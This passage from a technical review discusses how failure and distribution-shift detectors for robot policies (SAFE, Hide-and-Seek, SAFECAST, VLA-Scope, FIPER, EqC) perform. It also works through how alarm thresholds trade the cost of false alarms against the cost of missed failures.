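The detector may also take its measurement before much of the policy has run. For SmolVLA, the embedding came from the middle layer of the vision-language network. The part of the policy that generates movements then processed this information and could discard much of it.

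Suppose a policy's last step is linear and turns an embedding of 1,000 numbers into the seven that control the arm. The embedding can then change in at least 993 independent directions without affecting the action. A generic detector measures changes in all of them, as it did with brightness in the two-number example.

Those directions are hard to remove from the score because most policies are nonlinear and the information they need changes during a run. A policy that ignores brightness within its training range may also start responding to it under a much stronger lamp. The embedding can show that the lighting is unusual, but not whether the arm will still lift the mug.

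## Can a harmful shift be recognised before the robot fails?

Under a new lamp, the generic detectors in the SmolVLA tests raised alarms early, but they also flagged most of the runs that went on to succeed. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their cost-based tests, which hardly respond to a harmless lamp, can't respond to a harmful one until enough runs have gone badly. For the mug arm, whose training limit is 0.1, the tests can't respond until the arm has dropped at least two mugs. Most owners could accept that delay, but not if it meant two collisions between a delivery robot and a pedestrian.

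### Wind and the depth image

Input-based detectors can warn earlier, but they can't detect every harmful shift. In Farid and colleagues' fan experiment, the wind raised the drone's cost but didn't show up in its depth images, so only the costs of the flights revealed the shift.

Suppose the drone fails in 10% of flights in still air and 50% in wind, and the fan runs during half of all flights. Then even with more training data, the best possible prediction from the image is a 30% risk for every flight. An alarm threshold below 30% would set off the alarm on every flight and ground the drone, while a threshold above 30% would never set it off.

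A different sensor would help, and a later measurement might too. If the drone measured its position in flight, a monitor could detect it drifting off its planned path before it reached an obstacle. A wet mug may start to slide some time before it falls. A monitor that updates its prediction during the run can therefore catch some harms that the first image does not reveal.

### Errors that affect the plan

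Predicting the task's outcome is a compromise between measuring novelty and waiting for performance to drop. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), by Farid, Veer and others, applies this idea to self-driving cars. In these cars, one module predicts how other road users will move, and a planner uses those predictions to choose the car's path. The predictions are often wrong, so flagging every error would raise constant alarms. The paper's detector instead calculates how errors affect the planner's cost and flags only the harmful ones.

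Suppose the first module predicts that a pedestrian will stand still on the pavement, but she walks five metres away from the road. The error is large, but the car's path is as safe as before. If a cyclist moves half a metre further into the lane than predicted, the error is a tenth as large, but the car's path may now lead to a collision. Only the second error justifies an alarm, and although the alarm can't be raised until the cyclist has departed from the prediction, there may still be time before a collision.

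The method requires a planner with an explicit cost function. A policy that turns images directly into movements has no such planner, so researchers have trained monitors on the outcomes of past runs instead.

### Monitors trained on successes and failures

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) built one of these monitors, *SAFE*, for vision-language-action models. It uses the policy's *hidden state*, the numbers that the policy computes shortly before its output. A small second network, called a *probe*, turns these numbers into a failure score at each moment, without changing the policy. Each training run has a single label, success or failure, which SAFE applies to every moment of the run. Conformal calibration on successful runs then sets a score threshold that varies over the run.

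Park and colleagues object that most failed runs begin well. If a robot grasps a carrot properly and then misses the bowl, SAFE's labels treat the good grasp as an example of failure. Their own detector, Hide-and-Seek, also needs only one label per run, but its training imposes two requirements:

1. The highest score in a failed run should exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin.
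2. Within a failed run, the average score after the sharpest rise should exceed the average before it, also by a set margin.

Nobody has to mark when the failure began. When the researchers instead applied the run's label to every moment and left the rest of the design unchanged, balanced accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points for both policies tested.

The main tests used tasks that were not in the detectors' training data. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for Hide-and-Seek and the version of SAFE that performed better overall.

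| Policy and test | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks | Hide-and-Seek, familiar tasks | Hide-and-Seek, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 82.3 | 77.5 | 85.2 | 83.4 |
| π0, LIBERO | 87.0 | 80.1 | 88.5 | 89.2 |
| π0.5, VLABench (simulated) | 78.8 | 64.1 | 85.6 | 71.3 |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 99.2 | 79.7 | 96.6 | 91.4 |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen objects | 78.4 | 87.8 | 96.8 | 97.2 |

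Generic scores mostly did worse on new tasks, even though Park and colleagues adapted several of them to use the failed runs as well. With OpenVLA, the balanced accuracy of Mahalanobis distance fell from 67.0% on familiar tasks to 51.3% on new ones, barely better than guessing. Nearest-neighbour distance on VLABench was an exception, reaching 70.4% on new tasks, almost the same as Hide-and-Seek.

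To test whether the alarms came in time, the researchers had the multimodal model GPT-5.2 mark the first irreversible mistake in each failed run. Four people who checked 76 of the videos agreed with it in 91% of their ratings. In the LIBERO failures that Hide-and-Seek caught, its alarm came before the mistake by an average of 2% to 8% of the run's length. SAFE's alarms came after the mistake in three of four comparisons, by 27% of the run's length in the worst case. This is the best evidence here that a monitor can warn before an error, although the averages leave out missed failures and some individual alarms came late.

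The scores can also help prevent failures. When π0 generated several candidate movements and carried out the one with the lowest failure score, its success rate rose from 83.4% to 87.4%.

These tests changed the tasks, but not the lighting, textures or camera. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) examined SAFE under such changes. Their method keeps SAFE's input and design but adds runs in altered conditions to the data used to train the probe and set the threshold. In simulation, they added irrelevant objects to the scene or reworded the instruction, ran the policy again and recorded whether it succeeded. The test consisted of 2,406 runs from LIBERO-Plus, in which π0 succeeded 64% of the time and OpenVLA 29%. The tests on a real arm included clutter, new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

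The main measure was the *F1 score*, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of failures caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

The table gives the average over thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 10% to 90% of successful runs.

| Policy | SAFE | SAFECAST | Flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.713 | 0.753 | 0.527 |
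| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.831 |
| π0, real arm | 0.409 | 0.541 | 0.732 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.765 |

SAFECAST had a higher F1 than SAFE in all four cases, but for π0 on the real arm, flagging every run would have given a much higher F1 than either. If a share p of runs fail, flagging all of them gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), so when most runs fail, a detector can get a high F1 without telling failures from successes. OpenVLA's 0.873 is therefore less impressive than π0's 0.753 in simulation. At the threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, SAFECAST's F1 for π0 on the real arm was only 0.303.

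The researchers also tested whether more varied training runs would help, adding runs with three kinds of lighting, three tabletop textures and further ways of wording the instruction. The resulting monitors generally did worse than the original, whose training runs varied only in irrelevant objects and simple rewordings. Adding more kinds of change to the training data therefore does not reliably produce a monitor that copes with all of them.

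### Using the kind of shift as a clue

*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) gives the monitor information about what has changed. Before the robot moves, one classifier checks whether the image and instruction are unusual, and another assigns them to one of seven kinds of change, such as lighting, background or camera position. If the input is unusual, a logistic regression model then estimates the risk of failure after each action. The model uses the kind of change, 14 statistics about the movements so far, and a compressed average of the policy's hidden states.

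The researchers ran OpenVLA 1,400 times in altered scenes, with 200 runs for each kind of change, and labelled each run by its outcome. The policy failed in 649 runs. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% for changed layouts to 77.5% for a moved camera, so the kind of change helps predict failure but isn't enough to tell whether a particular run will fail. They fitted the models on nine tasks, tested them on the tenth, and repeated this for each task.

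The AUROC was 0.69 after 10 actions, 0.77 after 30 and 0.85 after 60, in runs of up to 220 actions. SAFE reached 0.81 after 60 actions. At that point, the predicted kind of change alone gave 0.67, and adding the movement statistics raised this to 0.79. Much of the useful information therefore came from the run itself rather than the initial scene.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on whether one counts only the risk estimate at a given step or every estimate up to that step. With a threshold of 0.5, the estimate after exactly 60 actions flagged 71% of the failures and 13% of the successes. A robot that stopped the first time its estimate reached 0.5 would have stopped by then in 84% of the failures and 51% of the successes. The second count is the relevant one for a robot that halts at every alarm. The first stage also left 216 of the 1,400 altered runs unflagged, so in actual use the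 system would not have estimated any risk for them. Of those 216 runs, 45 failed.

Two runs show the kind of mistakes the monitor makes. In one, the lighting had changed and the robot paused briefly while grasping an object. The estimated risk after 60 actions was 52%, but the robot went on to complete the task. In the other, the background had changed and the robot made small, apparently normal movements. The estimated risk was 42%, but the robot almost stopped moving shortly afterwards and never finished the task.

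"Before failure" also has a weaker meaning here than in Hide-and-Seek's tests. A run counts as a failure if the task is unfinished after 220 actions. A correct prediction after 60 actions comes long before that limit, but the robot may already have made the mistake that keeps it from finishing.

### From one visual shift to another

Zhu and colleagues tested their monitor on new tasks, but every kind of change in the test had also appeared in training. An owner can't list all the changes a robot will encounter, so a monitor is much more useful if it also works for kinds of change that weren't in its training data.

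It may not, because a probe can learn to recognise the disturbance instead of the failure. Suppose a policy's hidden state consists of the mug's position p and the scene's brightness b. A logistic regression model estimates the risk as

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁p + w₂b + c)))

Training chooses w₁, w₂ and c to separate failures from successes. If the training runs used many lamps and the arm failed equally often under each, w₂ will be close to 0 and brightness will barely affect the predicted risk. But if most failures happened under a dim lamp, w₂ will be large. The monitor will then do well in tests with the same lamps, but it will assign a high risk to any dim scene, even one that a better-lit camera view or a retrained policy would make harmless. If the brightness never varied, the data don't determine w₂, so the monitor's response to a new lamp depends on incidental details of the training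 method.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested this by fitting a monitor under one disturbance and applying it to others. They ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, with 100 runs per condition, and altered only the image the policy received. One disturbance covered part of the image with a black rectangle, another shifted the whole image as if the camera had been jolted, and a third changed the strength of the red, green and blue channels. The rectangle reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%.

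The researchers recorded the activations of one layer of the policy at each step. They fitted a logistic probe on runs with the rectangle to separate the last 20 steps before a failure from steps more than 60 steps before it and from all steps of successful runs. An automatic rule marked the time of failure, for instance when the gripper dropped an object or made too little progress over 25 steps. They then tested whether the probe ranked steps within 15 steps of a failure above the other steps of failed runs.

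With the rectangle, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.972. All of these steps came from failed runs with a rectangle in the image, so the probe could not have reached this AUROC just by detecting the rectangle. A score based on how much the policy's actions varied when the researchers jittered the image slightly had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance.

The same probe, applied without refitting to failed runs with the shifted image, had an AUROC of 0.689. Some of what it had learned therefore carried over, but much less than the first result suggested. The *AUPRC*, roughly the average precision over all thresholds, fell from 0.352 to 0.062. So with the shifted image, only about 6% of the steps that the probe flagged would typically have been close to a failure.

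A simpler monitor, which used only the difference between the average failed run and the average successful one, fell from 0.654 to 0.635 with the new disturbance. The logistic probe therefore lost most of its advantage over this monitor, which suggests that the advantage came largely from details specific to the runs with the rectangle.

Those details may not all have been visual. The fitting and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so a test run with the rectangle may have nearly repeated a run the probe was fitted on. The shifted image led the policy to act differently, which would have made those test runs less like the fitting runs. The drop from 0.972 to 0.689 may reflect both the loss of near-repeats and the change of disturbance. Mahato and Ren accordingly describe their result as separating past runs, not predicting independent ones.

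The colour change could not test whether the probe predicts failure, because none of its 100 runs failed. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 43 failures in the unaltered scenes, which had the same starting positions, and it needs checking. If it is correct, the colour change was a harmless shift by the cost-based rule, and counting the probe's alarms in those runs would have directly tested whether it ignores harmless changes. The paper reports only ranking measures for this condition, which are undefined without failures.

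It does count warnings in unaltered scenes. The threshold was the 95th percentile of the scores at individual steps, and a warning began after two consecutive steps above it. The best probe averaged 3.32 warnings per run, and the other monitors averaged up to 6.05. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the policy often fails even in unaltered scenes. But the threshold was set on the same runs, so new runs could well produce more warnings. Much of the problem comes from setting the threshold for single steps instead of whole runs.

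With the rectangle, warnings rose to about ten per run, with a lead time of 182 steps. The probe was trained to warn only in the last 20 steps before a failure, so something other than an approaching failure probably triggered many of these warnings. The robot also performed a dummy action during each warning, which changed the rest of the run.

The evidence that monitors can predict failure under new kinds of change is therefore thin. It consists mainly of one transfer between two image disturbances, for one policy in five simulated tasks. Rajaprakash and colleagues provide some indirect support, because their simulated test included kinds of change absent from the added training runs. But it also included extra objects and reworded instructions, and the averages don't show where the improvement came from. Zhu and colleagues' 1,400 runs would allow a better test. Someone could fit a monitor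 on six kinds of change, test it on the seventh in a new task, and repeat this with each kind held out in turn.

### What failure labels cost

This type of monitor needs both failed and successful runs. The table gives the number of labelled runs used to fit each monitor and set its threshold, excluding test runs.

| Study and setting | Runs for fitting | Runs for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, each simulated test | 210 | 35 |
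| Park and colleagues, each real test | 72 | 12 |
| Rajaprakash and colleagues, OpenVLA, simulation | 706 | 167 |
| Rajaprakash and colleagues, π0, simulation | 539 | 140 |
| Rajaprakash and colleagues, π0, real arm | 76 | 72 |
| Zhu and colleagues, simulation | 1,260 | None (fixed at 0.5) |

At two minutes per run, including resetting the scene, the 148 real runs for π0 would take almost five hours, and the 1,260 runs of Zhu and colleagues would take 42 hours on a real robot. In simulation, a program can run the policy overnight and label each outcome.

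Failures become harder to collect as the policy improves. π0 failed in only 21 of 502 runs in the unaltered simulated scenes of Rajaprakash and colleagues. At that rate, collecting 100 failures would take about 2,400 runs. Altering the scene produces failures faster, but they may differ from those in normal use.

Training a probe in simulation helps somewhat. Rajaprakash and colleagues fitted one entirely on simulated runs and used real runs only to set the threshold. Its F1 on the real arm was 0.523, compared with 0.478 for a probe that used only real runs. Both are well below the 0.732 obtained by flagging every run.

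The labels can also go out of date when the policy is retrained. Retraining changes what the policy's hidden states represent, so the engineer would probably have to collect new runs and refit any probe that uses them. Cost-based tests also need new runs after retraining, to set a new limit, but those runs don't have to include failures.

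## What a false alarm costs against a missed failure

Even a monitor that measured the risk of failure exactly would need a rule for when to stop the robot. Suppose the risk for the current run is 20%. Four in five such runs would succeed without help, but stopping may still be right if a failure would break something valuable. People who agree about how well a policy works can therefore disagree about when the monitor should raise an alarm, because they differ on how bad a failure is compared with an unnecessary stop.

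### The risk at which an alarm pays

Let p be the probability that a run will fail if nobody intervenes. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, and M the extra cost of missing a failure compared with catching it. An alarm is a mistake only if the run would have succeeded, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Staying silent is a mistake only if the run fails, so its expected cost is pM. The alarm is the cheaper choice when pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as

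p > F / (F + M).

Suppose an arm moves parcels behind a fence in a warehouse. A false alarm takes two minutes of a worker's time, and dealing with a dropped parcel takes the worker six minutes longer than saving it after an alarm. The arm should raise an alarm when the risk of a drop exceeds 2/(2 + 6), or 25%.

Now suppose the same arm hands tools to people. A needless stop still wastes two minutes, but a failure may injure someone. If the owner considers an injury 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is about 0.01%. Here p must be the risk of injury, since most dropped tools hurt nobody. The 10,000 is a crude guess, but any plausible number gives a very low threshold.

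The two thresholds require very different amounts of evidence in a new room. Eleven successes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the warehouse arm's failure rate there is below 25%. Showing that the second arm injures people in fewer than 0.01% of runs would take about 30,000 runs without an injury. Until then, an unfamiliar room is a good reason to stop the second arm but a weak reason to stop the warehouse arm. The second arm needs similar evidence in familiar rooms too. If its risk is above the threshold everywhere, a lower speed or a softer gripper would help more than a better detector.

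A threshold can be set correctly and still produce mostly false alarms. When the warehouse arm stops at a failure risk of just over 25%, almost three in four of those stops turn out to be unnecessary, but they are still worth making.

The rule applies directly to monitors that estimate a probability of failure. The monitor of Zhu and colleagues does this, and its threshold of 0.5 is right only if a false alarm costs as much as a missed failure. A novelty score isn't a probability, so it needs a different form of the rule. If a share π of all runs fail, an alarm pays at a score s when

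(frequency of s in failed runs) / (frequency of s in successful runs) > (F/M) × (1 − π)/π.

If 5% of runs fail and a missed failure costs ten times as much as a false alarm, an alarm is justified only when the score is at least 1.9 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Calibration on successful runs measures only how common the score is in those runs, so it can limit false alarms but can't show whether the limit suits the costs.

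### A thousand runs with fifty failures

When failures are rare, even a fairly good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a policy fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, and the detectors match their average performance in the tests of Römer and colleagues (2026). The generic detector logpZO flagged 42% of successful runs and caught about 70% of failures in those tests, so here it would raise about 400 false alarms and catch about 35 failures. Velocity-field disagreement (VFD), which compares two copies of the policy, flagged 19% of successful runs and caught about 63% of failures, so it would raise about 180 false alarms and catch about 32 failures.

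| | logpZO | VFD |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 399 | 181 |
| Failures caught | 35 | 32 |
| Failures missed | 15 | 18 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 8% | 15% |

On these averages, logpZO is never the best choice, however much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm. VFD raises 218 fewer false alarms than logpZO but misses three more failures, so logpZO is better than VFD only if one missed failure is worse than about 70 false alarms. In that case, stopping every run is better than either, with 950 false alarms and no missed failures. Stopping every run is better than VFD once a missed failure is worse than about 43 false alarms. VFD is better than having no detector only if a missed failure is worse than about six false alarms.

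The three sets of tests gave very different results, which the averages don't show. The next table applies each set's results to the same 1,000 runs.

| Test | logpZO: false alarms / caught | VFD: false alarms / caught | logpZO is cheaper than VFD if a missed failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-pushing, familiar conditions | 124 / 10 | 105 / 19 | Never cheaper |
| LIBERO-Plus, altered scenes | 599 / 50 | 323 / 46 | About 80 false alarms |
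| Real arm, extra objects | 485 / 45 | 124 / 30 | About 24 false alarms |

On the real arm, VFD misses 20 failures and logpZO only five. If a missed failure were about 24 to 93 times as bad as a false alarm, logpZO would be the best choice there. Above 93, it would be better to stop every run. A novelty detector like logpZO may therefore be worth its many false alarms when failures are serious, but not so serious that the robot shouldn't work unattended at all.

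The 50 failures in 1,000 runs are an assumption. The policies in these tests succeeded in 20% to 56% of runs, and the detectors might perform differently with a policy that succeeds in 95%. If half of the runs failed, about 77% of VFD's alarms would be correct instead of 15%. Improving the policy therefore makes each alarm less likely to be correct, even if the detector works as well as before.

### People who stop responding

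These calculations assume that somebody responds to every alarm. A worker who has walked over to the robot 12 times and found a problem once may stop hurrying, or may switch the detector off. Hospital staff call a similar problem with patient monitors alarm fatigue.

In the first table, logpZO catches 35 failures and VFD catches 32, so if workers ignored one in ten of logpZO's alarms and none of VFD's, the two would prevent about the same number of failures. If workers ignored half of logpZO's alarms, it would prevent about 18. Römer and colleagues scored the alarms on recorded runs, so they couldn't measure how people would respond to them. How quickly workers lose trust in a robot's alarms is therefore an important unknown when comparing the harm from false alarms with the harm from missed failures.

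### Requiring both warnings or accepting either

FIPER combines a novelty score with a measure of how scattered the policy's plans are. Römer and colleagues (2025) compared a version that raises an alarm only when both measures give a warning with one that raises an alarm when either does. The last two columns apply their average results to 1,000 runs with 50 failures.

| Rule and threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone | First alarm (share of maximum run length) | False alarms | Failures missed |
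|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, varying over the run | 91% | 65% | 0.30 | 333 | 4 or 5 |
| Either, varying over the run | 100% | 5% | 0.02 | 903 | 0 |
| Both, constant | 59% | 87% | 0.45 | 124 | 20 or 21 |
| Either, constant | 93% | 43% | 0.20 | 542 | 3 or 4 |

With the varying threshold, accepting either warning catches every failure, but only because it flags nearly every run almost immediately. An operator could get much the same result by supervising every run. Römer and colleagues suggest accepting either warning when failures could endanger people or damage expensive objects, and they advise using the constant threshold with this rule.

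The constant version that accepts either warning catches only one more failure in 1,000 runs than the best version that needs both, and it raises 209 more false alarms. Its main benefit is that its first alarm comes earlier, after 20% of the maximum run length instead of 30%. The earlier alarm could matter more than the extra failure caught, because an alarm is useful only if it leaves time to intervene.

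### Allowing false alarms on purpose

For dangerous settings, Farid and colleagues suggest letting their cost-based detector wrongly declare a shift harmful up to 90% of the time but wrongly declare one harmless at most 10% of the time.

Even a 90% limit has only a moderate effect on the mug arm. With ten attempts and a training limit of 0.1, the detector at the usual 5% setting declares a shift only when the average cost exceeds 0.50, which takes six dropped mugs. At the 90% setting, the average must exceed about 0.18, which takes two.

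| True failure rate | Chance of an alarm, 5% setting | Chance of an alarm, 90% setting |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Below 0.1% | 3% |
| 10% | Below 0.1% | 26% |
| 30% | 5% | 85% |

If the arm fails in 10% of training runs, a harmless shift sets off a false alarm at most 26% of the time under the 90% setting. This is far below the permitted rate because the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of costs. In return, the chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate to 30% goes from 5% to 85%. The setting would suit an owner who can check the robot cheaply after an alarm but would find further failures expensive.

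The 10% limit is less useful for the mug arm, because even ten successes in a row would be too few for the detector to classify a shift as harmless.

### Needless takeovers and failures that nobody can undo

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EqC*, argue against treating unfamiliarity as a reason to intervene, because an adaptable policy may cope with an unfamiliar scene, and taking over would then be unnecessary and disruptive. Robots also fail in ordinary scenes, so the researchers label runs only by whether the robot completed the task.

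Their policy starts from a random sequence of movements and improves it in steps, each of which should raise a learned quantity called the *energy*. The detector measures how far this rise departs from the pattern seen in the demonstrations, and gives an alarm if the departure stays large over several rounds of planning. In simulation it caught 77.9% of failures and flagged 8.5% of successful runs. At those rates, 1,000 runs with 50 failures would produce 39 correct alarms and 81 false ones, so about one alarm in three would be correct. This is better than VFD's average, but the policies and tests differ, and setting the threshold took 1,203 labelled runs, including failures. The test also pooled unaltered scenes with seven kinds of change, so the 8.5% doesn't show how often a new lamp or wall caused a false alarm.

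Labelling runs by outcome shows which alarms are false, but not how much harm a false alarm does. That also depends on what happens after the alarm. In EqC, an expert takes over and completes the task, and the recording becomes training data. On a block-stacking task, the policy's success rate rose from 0% to 96.7% after 30 such recoveries. It reached only 58.3% when a skilled operator decided when to step in. The better policy therefore makes up for some of the time spent on takeovers, although the comparison doesn't separate needed takeovers from needless ones.

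Outcome labels can also hide danger. If an arm swings a knife close to a person's hand and then completes its task, the run counts as a success and an alarm during it counts as false, even though most people would have wanted that alarm. A graded cost, such as the one Farid and colleagues use for their drone, would record the near miss.

Another argument for precaution is that some failures can't be undone. A warehouse arm can pick up a dropped parcel and learn from the mistake, but retraining can't undo an injury to someone's hand. This argument is strong for robots near people but weak for an arm behind a fence. Even near people, it justifies stopping the robot in unfamiliar scenes only if those scenes carry a higher risk of injury.

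### Cheaper responses than stopping

A robot doesn't have to stop at every alarm. Farid and colleagues mention that a drone could switch to a highly conservative policy instead of ceasing to operate, and Richter and Roy's car slowed down. A robot arm could show its plan on a screen and ask a person to confirm it. Less disruptive responses lower F, so the robot can use them even when the risk of failure is lower.

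Suppose a failure costs 100 minutes. Calling a person costs ten minutes and prevents every failure, while slowing down costs one minute and prevents half of them. The expected costs in minutes are

- 100p for carrying on
- 1 + 50p for slowing down
- 10 for calling a person.

The robot should carry on if the risk is below 2%, slow down between 2% and 18%, and call a person above 18%. If it could not slow down, it should call a person above 10%. The option to slow down therefore lets it react to smaller risks and interrupt people less often.

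An engineer could have the robot slow down after either of FIPER's two warnings and call a person only after both. A new lamp would then slow the robot, but the robot wouldn't call a worker across the warehouse unless the policy's plans were scattered too.

Another possibility is to reduce the human effort that takeovers require. Zhang and colleagues replaced the human expert with an AI agent based on GPT-6 Astra, which took over a garment-folding task whenever the detector raised an alarm. After retraining on six of the agent's recoveries, the policy's success rate rose from 30% to 100% in 20 trials. The agent first had to practise both the full task and taking over partway through on the real robot.

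Responses that cause little disruption, such as slowing down, help only if they reduce the risk. A slower car has more time to brake, but a robot arm reaching for the wrong spot will miss the mug at any speed unless someone uses the extra time to correct it.
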